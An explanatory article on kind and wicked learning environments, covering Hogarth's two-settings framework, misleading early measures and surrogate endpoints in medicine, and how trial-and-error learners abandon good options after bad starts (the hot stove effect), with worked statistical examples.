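# Kind and Wicked Learning Environments: When Early Feedback Misleads a Learner About Long-Run Performance

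## What makes a learning environment kind or wicked

People, organisations and computer programs learn from the results of their actions. How well they learn depends partly on them and partly on the conditions under which they receive those results. In the 2001 book *Educating Intuition*, the psychologist Robin Hogarth divided these conditions into kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, the lessons of experience hold up when the learner applies them, whereas in a wicked one, the learner can come away from experience convinced of the wrong lesson.

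Hogarth introduced the idea with a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. Early in the twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital had a reputation for recognising typhoid fever in its first stages. The physician believed the disease showed in the tongue, and felt patients' tongues before making a forecast. The forecasts always came true because the physician did not wash between patients and was giving them typhoid. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) quotes Thomas's verdict that the physician was "a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary", the New York cook notorious for spreading the disease.

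The feedback in this story was plentiful and accurate. The patients really did fall ill, and a hundred more cases would only have strengthened the physician's belief. But the physician never saw what happened to patients whose tongues looked suspicious and whom nobody had touched.

In the 2001 definition, as Hogarth and colleagues restate it, feedback in a wicked environment is poor, misleading or missing altogether. In a kind environment it is accurate and plentiful, and it ties outcomes directly to the right actions or judgments. A chapter from the following year, Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, adds a requirement of speed: kind feedback is "timely and veridical". The chapter traces the distinction to work that Hogarth published with Hillel Einhorn in 1978, which showed that learners' own actions can distort the feedback they get. Someone who smiles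 at an acquaintance and gets a smile back may conclude that the acquaintance likes them, when without the first smile there might have been no second. Taking one action also hides what the alternatives would have produced. (A lasting form of this is the hot stove effect, where a learner drops an option after one bad result and never tries it again.)

Hogarth's examples of kind and wicked environments are widely repeated. Learning Spy's *is teaching a wicked game*, a post on a teaching blog, reproduces the kind case, a meteorologist who knows how weather systems develop and soon finds out whether each forecast was right. The wicked case is an emergency room physician. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay on a business site, explains, quoting Hogarth's book, that patients with minor complaints go home to their own doctors and serious cases go to another ward,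 so emergency staff see the short-term results but rarely learn how the treatment turned out. They also have few chances to experiment, and often cannot tell whether a case was forgiving, meaning that many treatments would have worked.

### The two-settings framework

Hogarth and colleagues explain what "poor, misleading or missing" feedback has in common by distinguishing two settings. A person gathers information in the learning setting, L, and uses it to predict or choose in the target setting, T. Elementary statistics assumes that both are random samples from one population, but in life they often are not. The question to ask of any experience is therefore how closely the contents of L match those of T.

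The article illustrates six possible relations between L and T with the example of a personnel manager who has learned from past applicants how a test score relates to job performance and now applies that knowledge to new applicants. Cases A and B are kind, and the other four are wicked.

- **Case A.** L and T match exactly. Scores and performance lie on a straight line, so the test predicts performance perfectly.
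- **Case B.** L and T match apart from random error. High scorers tend to do better, with scatter around the line.
- **Case C.** L is only a part of T. The manager never hired anyone who scored below 10, and so has no idea how such people would have done. Survivorship bias has the same structure: failed entrepreneurs disappear from view, and the survivors make a new venture look safer than it is.
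- **Case D.** T is only a part of L. The local university has lowered its admission standards, highly qualified graduates no longer apply, and the manager has not noticed. The link between score and performance may still hold for the people who do apply, but the manager will expect better hires than the pool can supply.
- **Case E.** L and T overlap in part, for a systematic reason. Everyone the manager hires gets special treatment, such as an excellent mentor, which raises their performance, and the test gets credit that belongs to the mentor. Self-fulfilling prophecies fall here, including the typhoid physician's. So do situations that combine the gaps of C and D.
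- **Case F.** L and T have nothing in common. The manager judges candidates by physical appearance, which has no bearing on how they perform.

Hogarth and colleagues classify case B as kind even though a noisy test can be a very bad guide. They concede that with enough noise, prediction in case B could be worse than in a wicked case such as C, but they separate kind from wicked by whether the error is random or systematic. This distinction matters because more observations reduce only random error. Suppose each observation equals the true value, plus a fixed bias b, plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Averaging n independent observations shrinks the random part to σ/√n and leaves b unchanged. If σ is 10 points and b is 5, a single observation is too erratic to inspire much trust. After 100 observations, the random part is down to 1 point but the bias is still 5, so the learner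 has a precise estimate of the wrong number and is likely to be more confident in it.

Real cases usually mix kind and wicked features, and Hogarth and colleagues treat kindness as a matter of degree, with A kinder than B, and B kinder than E or F. The typhoid physician created the mismatch, but a learner can also face one without causing it, as when someone has to predict beyond the range of any past data (case C).

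People don't correct for the mismatch because they assume by default that there isn't one. In *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, Hogarth and Soyer (2016) attribute many errors of inference to this unspoken assumption. The 2015 article suggests that people make it because a rough sense of direction is often all they need, and because assuming a match takes little thought. It adds that even a careful person who knows that cases are missing may have no clear way to adjust for them, because the right adjustment depends on what those cases would have shown. This last reason seems the most important, since it means that being aware of the problem does not solve it.

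Hogarth and colleagues say that they have not explicitly considered environments that change over time, and they provisionally class them as wicked, probably case E. They allow one exception, which matters for comparing early results with late ones. If a learner can infer the pattern of change from experience, the environment can be kind. Their example is the seasons in New York, where January is systematically colder than July. A newcomer who expected July to resemble January would be badly wrong, but anyone who has lived through both knows what to expect.

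The same reasoning extends to delay, although the article does not apply it there. A fruit grower who grafts a tree waits years for the crop. If the grower keeps track of which graft went on which tree and is still there when the fruit comes, the experience matches what the next planting will require, so the learning is slow but accurate. The orchard would fall short of kind under the 2002 wording, which requires timely feedback. Under the two-settings definition, delay harms learning only when it breaks the match, either because the learner stops watching before the result arrives or because so much else has happened in between that nobody can tell what caused it. The later definition works better here because it distinguishes slow feedback from misleading feedback.

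### Unpredictable environments and misleading ones

Hogarth's distinction reached a wider audience through a collaboration between Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Klein had studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders, who usually think of a single plan and find that it is good enough. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they reported that they agreed most of the time, including on two conditions that must hold before anyone should trust an expert's intuition.

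The environment must be predictable enough, with stable relationships between cues a person could in principle identify and the events that follow. The person must also have had adequate opportunity to learn those relationships through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. Researchers who probed specific incidents identified cues behind these judgments that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A predictable environment can still involve chance. Kahneman and Klein count poker, another example of case B, as a highly valid environment because skill reliably improves a player's bets even though any single hand may go badly.

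Feeling certain does not show that the conditions hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted.

An environment can fail these tests by being unpredictable or by being wicked, and the two are easy to confuse. An unpredictable environment offers little or nothing to learn. Kahneman and Klein put the future prices of individual stocks in this class, since any public information that predicted a price would already have moved it. They also include long-range political forecasts, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A wicked environment has regularities, sometimes very clear ones, but they mislead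 the learner.

Waters and Gobet note in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* that roulette is a kind learning environment because gamblers get abundant, fast and accurate feedback. They still can't learn to predict the outcome, because a balanced wheel has no relationship between cue and outcome to find. Gamblers do find spurious patterns, but one who kept honest records for long enough would see them disappear, whereas honest records would have made the typhoid physician even more certain. When someone chooses between two options, an unpredictable environment leaves them with a coin toss, while a misleading one can make their choices reliably worse than chance.

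Waters and Gobet also use "wicked" more narrowly than Hogarth did. They call an environment "unkind" if its feedback is inconsistent or delayed, and "wicked" only in the extreme case where the feedback is inaccurate and the learner ends up with incorrect relationships instead of none. This usage has some merit, since Case F fits poorly among the wicked cases of the two-settings framework. A manager who checked physical appearance against job performance would find no relationship, which is closer to roulette than to typhoid. But the narrow usage doesn't clearly classify the emergency room, where the feedback is accurate but dangerous because it stops so early.

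In their 2009 article, Kahneman and Klein say that expertise is usually "fractionated": professionals have real skill in some of their tasks and little in others, and have trouble telling which are which. Kahneman's examples are finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts. They may get ample feedback that supports their confidence, typically on short-term tasks, but feedback on their failures in long-term judgment is late, rare and ambiguous. A therapist can see within the hour whether a remark helped a patient to open up, but may never learn whether the patient was better five years later. The therapist's justified confidence in the short-term task then spreads to the long-term one, without evidence to support it.

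### How popular accounts use the words

Most people who know the terms today know them from *Range*, a 2019 book by the journalist David Epstein, which argues that early specialisation suits fewer fields than its advocates think. Epstein defines wicked domains broadly. Overcoming Bias' *Range*, a blog review of the book, quotes him describing them as domains where the rules are often unclear or incomplete, patterns may not repeat or may not be obvious, and feedback is often "delayed, inaccurate, or both". He gave much the same account in an interview for Tes' *The problem of 'wicked' learning environments* (2020), where he added that the rules may change and named golf as the epitome of a kind environment.

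This combines several things that can occur separately. Unclear rules and a lack of repeating patterns are features of the task, while late or inaccurate feedback is a feature of how results reach the learner. The book keeps Hogarth's original idea as the extreme case, in which experience "will reinforce the exact wrong lessons", but readers tend to remember the broader sense. For instance, the blog post *range inefficiency* (2019) describes most fields of human endeavour as "complex, or 'wicked'", as if the words were interchangeable.

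An ill-structured domain is not the same as a wicked learning environment, as Commoncog argues convincingly. A domain is ill-structured when the same concept shows up very differently from one instance to the next, as "competitive advantage" does across businesses or "heart attack" does across patients. This is a property of the subject matter and doesn't determine what feedback a learner gets. Someone in a well-structured domain can never hear how things turned out, while someone in an ill-structured one can track the result of every decision for years, as investors try to do by writing down their reasons at the time and reviewing them later. The essay concludes that people in any field can, with effort, construct kinder learning environments for themselves.

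This is right as a point about definitions, and Waters and Gobet agree that the learning environment can be changed, unlike the task. Hogarth and Soyer have built kind environments by having people watch simulated outcomes. Such changes have limits, however. A decision journal can supply missing feedback and keep people from remembering their decisions as better than they were, but it cannot create regularity in a market that has none.

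A "wicked problem" in social planning is a separate idea from a wicked learning environment. The term dates from the 1960s and refers to policy questions with no agreed formulation and no final solution.

### Early measures, long-run outcomes and the defects of feedback

An early measure is a result that someone observes soon after an action and uses to judge it. A long-run outcome is the later result that the learner or evaluator ultimately cares about. For the emergency physician, the early measure might be whether the patient was stable on leaving the room, and the long-run outcome might be whether the patient recovered.

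The usual summary of how the two relate is the correlation coefficient. For a set of options with early measures x and long-run outcomes y, whose averages are x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

and it always lies between −1 and 1. A positive correlation means that options with better early results tend to have better long-run outcomes. A negative correlation means that they tend to have worse ones. Suppose three training methods give scores of 60, 70 and 80 at the end of the course, and 75, 70 and 65 a year later. Then r is −1, and anyone who picks the method with the best score on the last day has picked the worst of the three.

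A trial-and-error learner is a person, organisation or program that repeats what has worked and drops what has not. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that builds such programs. They try actions, receive numerical rewards, and shift towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Trial-and-error learners depend heavily on their environment because they act on whatever results they get, whether or not those results indicate anything that matters later.

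Feedback can let such a learner down in four ways:

- Missing feedback never arrives, as with the applicants nobody hired. More experience of the same kind leaves the gap as it was.
- Noisy feedback contains random error, which averages out over many observations.
- Delayed feedback arrives after the learner has taken further actions, so that its cause is hard to identify. Good records can often repair this.
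- Inverted feedback is an early measure that tends to be better for options whose long-run outcome is worse.

Commoncog reproduces a checklist from Hogarth's book for people wondering whether to trust their own intuition. Its questions cover how clear the feedback was, how soon it came and what part luck played. It covers inversion only indirectly, in a question about whether something such as a self-fulfilling prophecy had compromised the feedback. Yet inversion is the defect that most harms a diligent learner, because every additional observation pushes the learner further towards the worse option. If the outcome that matters is the patients' health, the typhoid physician's feedback was inverted, because feeling more tongues made the forecasting record look better while making more patients ill.

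An early measure that is negatively correlated with long-run performance is still informative to someone who knows the correlation is negative. A correlation of −0.8 supports predictions as accurate as a correlation of 0.8, provided the learner reverses their direction. A learner who has seen both early and long-run results can allow for this. The danger is greatest for a learner who sees only the early measure and assumes that good early results lead to good long-run results.

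## How an early measure can predict the opposite of the final result

Early and long-run results can point in opposite directions even when every measurement is accurate and no learner has yet acted on them. Sometimes the options that start well also grow slowly. In other cases an action improves the early measure but affects the outcome by another route as well. (Selection can also reverse a correlation, by letting only some cases into the sample, as career records will show.)

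### Good starts and slow growth

Suppose that each option's performance follows a straight line,

P(t) = s + g·t

where s is the starting level and g is the growth per period. The options might be training methods, job candidates or young trees in an orchard. The early measure is P(0), which equals s, and the long-run outcome is P(T), the performance at some later time T.

Covariance shows how the two relate across options. It is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, and it always has the same sign as their correlation, which is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Since P(T) is a sum, its covariance with s splits into two parts:

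Cov(P(0), P(T)) = Cov(s, s + g·T) = Var(s) + T·Cov(s, g)

Var(s), the variance of the starting levels, is positive whenever the options differ at the start. If growth has nothing to do with the start, the whole expression is positive and early leaders tend to stay ahead. It turns negative only when

Cov(s, g) < −Var(s)/T.

The right-hand side approaches zero as T increases. So any negative relation between start and growth, however weak, will reverse the correlation if the lines stay straight for long enough.

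If Var(s) = 1, Var(g) = 0.09 and Cov(s, g) = −0.2, the covariance between early and late performance is 1 − 0.2T, which is zero at T = 5 and −1 at T = 10. The variance of P(10) is 1 + 2·10·(−0.2) + 100·0.09 = 6, so the correlation at T = 10 is −1/√6, or about −0.41. The last column below gives the chance that the early leader of two randomly chosen options is still ahead, assuming s and g are jointly normal.

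| Time T | Covariance | Correlation | Early leader still ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 67% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | −1 | −0.41 | 37% |
| 20 | −3 | −0.56 | 31% |

The early measure is the same in every row, but differences in growth add up each period while the head start stays fixed. In this example, each extra point at the start goes with 0.2 points less growth per period, so a one-point lead disappears after five periods on average. Someone who checked the measure against results at T = 1 would find it excellent, but would be badly wrong to use it to predict results at T = 10.

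No reversal is possible if the horizon T is short enough. The covariance of s and g can't exceed the product of their standard deviations in magnitude, so the correlation stays positive as long as T is below the standard deviation of s divided by that of g. Here that ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 periods. Early results are therefore safest to rely on where options differ a lot at the start and little in how fast they improve.

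Waiting a little before taking the first measurement can change its correlation with later performance from negative to positive. The covariance between performance at time t and growth is Cov(s, g) + t·Var(g), which rises with t as the fast growers move up the ranking. In the example, it reaches zero at t = 0.2/0.09, or about 2.2. A measure taken after that point correlates positively with performance at every later time. Performance at t = 3 has a correlation of about 0.57 with performance at T = 10, compared with −0.41 for performance at the start.

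The true relation between starting level and growth is negative in some cases and positive in others. Studies of blood pressure have found that adults with high initial readings tend to show faster increases, while a study of children found the opposite. *Understanding Correlates of Change by Modeling Individual Differences in Growth* (Rogosa and Willett, 1985) addresses this by combining a model of each individual's growth with a model of how that growth depends on individual characteristics, including starting level.

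Measurement error can make a reversal look more likely than it is. An error that raises the first score lowers the apparent gain by the same amount. If the error has variance Var(e), the covariance between observed start and observed gain is T·Cov(s, g) − Var(e), where s is the true starting level, g is the growth rate and T is the time between the two scores. This covariance is negative even when start and growth are unrelated. The effect, called regression to the mean, makes early leaders slip back towards the average. It can't by itself put them below the average, because independent errors leave the covariance between the first and last scores unchanged.

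The other is a ceiling. Many kinds of performance level off, and low starters may grow faster only because they have further to go. Suppose that each option approaches its own maximum M at a common rate k, so that P(t) = M − (M − s)·e^(−kt). Then

Cov(P(0), P(t)) = e^(−kt)·Var(s) + (1 − e^(−kt))·Cov(s, M).

If every option has the same maximum, Cov(s, M) is zero and the covariance between starting and later performance stays positive. Options that start low narrow the gap but never overtake those that start high. An analyst who fitted straight lines to the first few periods would find slower growth among the high starters and wrongly forecast a reversal. In this model, a reversal requires high starters to have lower maximums.

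### Effects that bypass the early measure

A surrogate is an early measure used in place of a long-run outcome to judge a treatment or other change. Medicine relies heavily on surrogates because waiting for deaths or disabilities takes years. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives two American examples. Regulators approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and results two years later showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. They approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced visible plaque in the brain, but according to the paper, later results showed no benefit to patients.

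A simple equation covers both endings and a worse one. Let a be the action's effect on the surrogate, b the change in the outcome that one unit of the surrogate causes, and d the direct effect, meaning whatever the action does to the outcome without passing through the surrogate. Then

total effect = a·b + d.

Suppose a drug raises a blood measure by 10 points and each point adds 0.3 months of life, for a gain of 3 months. If the drug also damages the liver, which shortens life by 5 months, the total effect is 3 − 5 = −2 months. A second drug raises the measure by only 4 points and has no other effect, so it adds 1.2 months. Anyone who compares the two drugs on the blood measure alone will choose the one that shortens life. Similarly, in a trial described in a later section, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths.

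One harmful drug does not make the measure inverted in general. Across a set of possible actions with the same b, the relation between the surrogate effect and the total effect is

Cov(a, a·b + d) = b·Var(a) + Cov(a, d),

which has the same form as the growth equation, with the direct effect in the place of growth. Consider three drugs that raise the measure by 2, 6 and 10 points. If each has a side effect that costs 2 months, their total effects are −1.4, −0.2 and +1 months. Two of the three do harm, yet the surrogate still ranks them correctly. If the side effect instead costs half a month for every point of improvement, the totals are −0.4, −1.2 and −2 months, and the drug that looks best is the worst.

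*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* makes the same distinction in explaining why a surrogate can predict patients' survival even when treatment effects on the surrogate do not predict effects on survival. If a treatment's toxicity is unrelated to the surrogate, improvements in the surrogate can still predict improvements in survival, but toxicity that rises in proportion to the benefit may cancel it. Proportional harm seems more worrying because it is easy to see how it would happen. A higher dose often strengthens both the intended effect and the side effects.

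### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989) made the classic attempt to define a valid surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. Earlier definitions required a good correlation with the true endpoint, the outcome that a trial is really about. Prentice added a stricter requirement, that a test of whether the treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint.

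To make this checkable, Prentice proposed the following condition. Let λ(t) be the rate at which patients who are still alive at time t die, S(t) the history of the surrogate up to then, and x the treatment. The criterion is

λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t)).

Knowing which treatment a patient received must add nothing to the forecast of the death rate once the analyst knows the patient's surrogate history. The surrogate must also carry some information about the death rate, and the treatment's effects on it must not cancel out exactly. In the simple equation, d must be zero and b must be nonzero.

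The growth example fails this test. Two options with the same score at the start can have different growth rates, so knowing which option produced the score improves the forecast of P(T). Prentice discusses a similar case, using deaths in the first two years of a trial as a surrogate for overall mortality. This surrogate works only if death rates after the second year don't depend on the treatment.

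A measure can be valid in this sense for comparing some treatments but not others. Blood pressure readings might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs, which affect the heart in a different way. Smoking records could help compare educational programmes meant to prevent lung cancer, but they would be useless for comparing preventive drugs.

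Prentice's longest example shows how hard the criterion is to meet. Researchers wanted to judge breast cancer screening by how many women developed "advanced" cancer, without waiting for deaths. The definition of advanced has to be broad enough that women who don't meet it have almost no risk of dying of the disease. It also has to be strict enough that, among women who do meet it, those who were screened die at the same rate as those who were not. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet, and there may be no definition that meets both.

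Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about using early measures in place of final results, citing the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial. The treated group achieved important improvements in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol compared with the control group, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. Prentice suggested that lowering risk factors may take a long time to reduce deaths and may never fully undo earlier damage.

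Analysts can test the criterion on data that contain both the surrogate and the outcome. However, *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the statistical model behind the criterion leaves out common causes of the two. A treated patient may have a good reading because of the drug, and an untreated patient may have the same reading because of good health. Comparing them is not the same as holding the surrogate fixed by experiment, so it may not isolate the drug's direct effect on the outcome.

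### The surrogate paradox

Prentice's criterion concerns whether a treatment has an effect, not whether that effect is good or bad. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed in *Criteria for surrogate end points* that a treatment can have a positive effect on a surrogate, and the surrogate a positive effect on the true endpoint, while the treatment has a negative effect on the true endpoint. This can happen even when the surrogate meets the established criteria. They named it the surrogate paradox.

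A drug can improve an early measure and still lower survival, even if it affects survival only through that measure. In a hypothetical example, patients have a low, medium or high reading, scored 0, 1 and 2, and their chances of survival are 20%, 80% and 90%, with or without the drug. Without the drug, everyone has a medium reading, so the average score is 1 and 80% survive. With the drug, 60% of patients move up to high and 40% drop to low. The average score rises to 1.2, but survival falls to 0.6·90 + 0.4·20 = 62%. Although a higher reading is better for every patient, dropping from medium to low reduces the chance of survival by 60 percentage points, while rising from medium to high adds only 10, and both change the score by one point.

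Insisting on a surrogate that correlates strongly with the outcome is many people's first defence against such surprises, but it can fail. Baker and Kramer (2003) concluded in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* that even a perfect correlation between the surrogate and the true endpoint within each group of a randomised trial does not guarantee a correct inference. Suppose that every untreated patient's outcome equals their surrogate score, and that every treated patient's outcome equals their score minus 3. The correlation within each group is 1, yet if treatment raises the average score from 5 to 7, the average outcome falls from 5 to 4. The correlation describes how patients under the same treatment differ from one another, so a direct effect that shifts all the treated patients' outcomes equally does not change it.

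In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele set out conditions that would rule out the paradox, along with three questions for judging how great the danger is. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists them. One question is whether the treatment might have a negative direct effect on the outcome, as in the liver example.

A surrogate and an outcome may also be correlated because of confounding, meaning a common cause of both. Let a patient's general health U have variance 1, and let the surrogate be S = U + e, where e is independent variation with variance 0.25. Let the outcome be Y = 2U − 0.5S. Healthier patients tend to score higher on both S and Y, and the correlation between the two is about 0.81. But a drug that raises S by one point without changing general health lowers Y by half a point, so the correlation has the opposite sign from the drug's effect and is a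 misleading guide to treatment.

The forecast can still have the wrong sign if the treatment changes the surrogate in different people from those for whom the surrogate improves the outcome. Suppose that the treatment raises the surrogate by one point in 60 patients out of 100, and that this lowers their outcome by 1. In the other 40, a one-point rise would improve the outcome by 3, but the treatment doesn't change their surrogate. On average, the treatment raises the surrogate by 0.6, and a one-point rise in the surrogate improves the outcome by (40·3 − 60·1)/100 = 0.6. Multiplying these averages gives a forecast of +0.36. The true average effect is −0.6, because the treatment raises the surrogate only in the patients for whom a rise is harmful.

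Stricter conditions do exclude the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three that are sufficient when all of them hold:

- Within a treatment group, patients with higher surrogate values have a higher chance of exceeding any given level of the outcome.
- For every surrogate value, treatment makes it at least as likely that a patient exceeds that value.
- At any given surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well on the outcome as untreated ones.

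The drug that moved patients to high and low readings does not meet the second condition, because it makes a patient less likely to score above low. Baker and Kramer's case does not meet the third condition.

Hsiao and colleagues point out two limits to such conditions. They are sufficient but not necessary to rule out the paradox, so a failed check doesn't prove that the paradox is present. Researchers can also check them only in a study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, but a surrogate is meant for judging a new study that has not measured the outcome. The old study is the learning setting and the new one is the target setting, and the relation between surrogate and outcome may differ between them.

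One response is to ask how far the relation between surrogate and outcome would have to shift before the conclusion reversed. The analyst takes the curves linking the two in the old study, generates many altered versions within a chosen distance, and applies each one to the surrogate values in the new study. The conclusion is fairly robust if only very different curves imply harm, but the surrogate offers little protection if slightly altered curves often do. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) applies similar reasoning to evidence from several earlier trials. This is a sensible way to express doubt about the surrogate, but the answer depends on which curves the analyst considers plausible, and the new study's data can't settle that.

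### More data and known inversions

Collecting more early data can't correct the prediction when the early measure favors the worse option. In the growth example, an option A that starts one point ahead of option B but grows 0.2 points per period more slowly finishes one point behind after ten periods. Each early score contains normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. An evaluator who takes one early score from each option and picks the higher will choose A, the worse option, about 76% of the time. An evaluator who averages ten early scores from each will choose A about 99% of the time.

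A different kind of early data can help. If growth really follows a straight line, scores at times 0 and 1 determine the result at time 10:

P(10) = 10·P(1) − 9·P(0)

A higher first score now lowers an option's forecast, because for a given score at time 1 a lower start means faster growth. The forecast also multiplies random error in the two scores by a factor of √(10² + 9²), or about 13, so the evaluator needs many observations at both times. But with this method, more observations do bring the forecast closer to the truth.

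Even without such a model, a learner who knows about the inversion can prefer options that start low, because in the example each extra point at the start lowers the best forecast of P(10) by one point. This works only if the relation is stable. At T = 3, a learner who used the same rule would pick the worse options.

A measure from Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, makes it possible to calculate what a wrong sign costs. They forecast a treatment's effect on each person's outcome by multiplying its effect on that person's surrogate by a weight β (in the simplest version of their method). They then ask how much this reduces the average squared error, compared with ignoring the surrogate and forecasting no effect. Let c be the average product of the two effects and G the average squared effect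 on the surrogate. The reduction is

R = 2βc − β²G.

The best weight is β = c/G, which is negative for an inverted surrogate and gives R = c²/G whether c is positive or negative. If c = −0.4 and G = 1, the best weight is −0.4, which reduces the squared error by 0.16. A learner who gets the size right but assumes a positive sign uses +0.4 and gets R = −0.48. This increases the squared error by three times as much as the correct weight would have reduced it, so the learner would have done better without the surrogate.

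Nobody can observe c directly, because no patient is both treated and untreated. The data may fit a range of values for c, so Liu and colleagues choose the weight that performs best in the worst case the data allow. If c could lie anywhere between −0.4 and +0.4, with G still 1, every non-zero weight risks a loss, so the safest choice is β = 0.

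## What happens when a trial-and-error learner acts on early results

In the examples so far, every option kept producing results, whatever anyone thought of it. A trial-and-error learner usually sees results only from the options it chooses, and it chooses them based on earlier results. A bad first impression can therefore keep the learner from getting the information that would have corrected it, even when early results are accurate on average. Someone who watched all the options without choosing among them might be in case B of the two-settings framework, where experience matches the target apart from random error, but the learner ends up in case C, where part of the evidence is missing.

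### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) showed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that repeating successful actions creates a bias against options that at first seem worse than they are. This bias affects risky options, whose results vary a lot, and new ones. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, not even a cold one.

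In their model, a learner chooses repeatedly between two options. *Cautious Exploitation*, a later paper on how organisations search for better practices, describes the model's main assumptions. After each trial, the learner moves its belief about the chosen option part of the way towards the latest result. It tends to choose the option it rates higher, so it stops updating its belief about the other one. Practice can also make the learner better at the option it uses. The learner ends up avoiding risk and novelty even though it dislikes neither.

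A simpler rule makes it easy to calculate how large the effect can be. Suppose a safe option always pays 0, and a better one pays +3 or −1 with equal chance, averaging 1 point per trial. The learner starts with the better option and drops it permanently once its running total falls below zero. Let p be the chance that the learner ever drops the better option.

Half the time, the first trial pays −1 and the learner leaves at once. Otherwise the total is 3 and would have to fall four points to reach −1. Losses come one point at a time, and from any level the chance of ever falling one point below it is p, so the chance of falling four points is p⁴. Therefore

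p = 1/2 + p⁴/2,

which gives p ≈ 0.544. (The equation also has the solution p = 1, but that can't be right, because a total that grows by a point per trial on average will sometimes climb and never come back.) About 54% of learners abandon the better option. More than nine in ten of these leave after a single trial, and a learner who wins the first trial has only a 9% chance of leaving later.

Errors in the other direction don't last, because a learner who overrates an option keeps trying it. Suppose the option instead pays +1 or −3 with equal chance, so that it loses 1 point per trial on average. Half of the learners win the first trial, overrate the option and try it again. Every learner eventually drops it, after about 2.4 trials on average. By contrast, 54% of learners remain wrong about the good option in the long run.

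Some learners leave the good option because its payoffs vary. If it returned exactly 1 every time, no learner would leave it. The 2023 paper *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* applies this to people who start companies. After one devastating loss, a founder may return to paid employment and get no further evidence about how they would do with another venture.

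An option that needs practice can do even worse. Suppose its reward is −1 on first use and rises by one point with each further use, up to a maximum of 3. Every learner who follows the rule drops it after one trial, regardless of luck. The options in the earlier growth example that started low and improved quickly can be dropped early for the same reason.

One remedy is to try every option for longer. A learner who takes five trials before applying the rule abandons the good option only about 22% of the time, but its average loss on the bad option rises from 2.4 points to 5.6. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off, in which slower or less precise learning makes learners less likely to abandon good options that start badly but also keeps them on poor options for longer.

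*Cautious Exploitation* simulated learners choosing among many options. When results were noisy, learners did well if they changed their beliefs slowly, even though they nearly always chose the option they rated highest. Without noise, they needed to explore deliberately, because otherwise they stopped searching once they found a satisfactory option.

### Learners who keep coming back

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that a learner can become biased against an option by sampling it less after a bad start, even without abandoning it. In one example, an option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. On average, the ten extra samples bring a first average of +1 down to 1/6, while the single extra sample brings a first average of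 −1 up only to −2/3. The final average is negative 58.7% of the time, and its mean is −0.14. The bias disappears as the number of samples grows, but it can be large in the short run.

In a thesis on how animals choose between steady and variable food sources, Feldman explains why bad impressions last. An animal updates its memory of the variable source only when it tries that source. If it has a probability φ of doing so on each trial, given its current memory, that memory lasts 1/φ trials on average. Suppose good and bad memories are equally likely to form, with φ = 0.9 after good results and φ = 0.1 after bad ones. A good memory then lasts about 1.1 trials and a bad one lasts 10. The animal therefore chooses the variable source on 2 of every 11.1 trials, or 18% of the time, although the average of the two probabilities is 50%.

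The same calculation works for a standard model of trial-and-error learning. Suppose a safe option always pays 1, while a risky one pays 1.5 on average, with normally distributed payoffs and a standard deviation of 1. After trying the risky option, the learner moves its belief v a fraction α of the way towards the payoff. It then chooses the risky option with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(v − 1))),

where a higher β means that its choices follow its beliefs more closely. Averaging the durations, as Feldman does, gives a long-run share of risky choices of 1/(1 + e^k), where

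k = αβ²/(2(2 − α)) − β/2.

The first term reflects swings in the learner's belief about the risky option. These swings grow with α and make the learner choose the option less often, because low beliefs last longer than high ones. The second term reflects the option's higher average payoff. With β = 6 and α = 0.5, the learner eventually chooses the better option only about 5% of the time. With slower learning, at α = 0.2, it chooses that option 73% of the time.

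The learner ends up preferring the safe option whenever α(1 + β) is more than 2. Denrell derived this condition, and Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022) use it in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias in risky decision making*. In their simulations, learners who sometimes copied others' choices overcame this preference more often, because copying led them to try the risky option again.

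The effect should be weaker if the learner gets information about an option without having to choose it. Feldman shows that the effect weakens when an experimenter forces an animal to try the variable source between free choices. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* found a small difference of this kind in people. Participants who received full feedback chose the risky option 47% of the time, while those who received partial feedback chose it 44% of the time.

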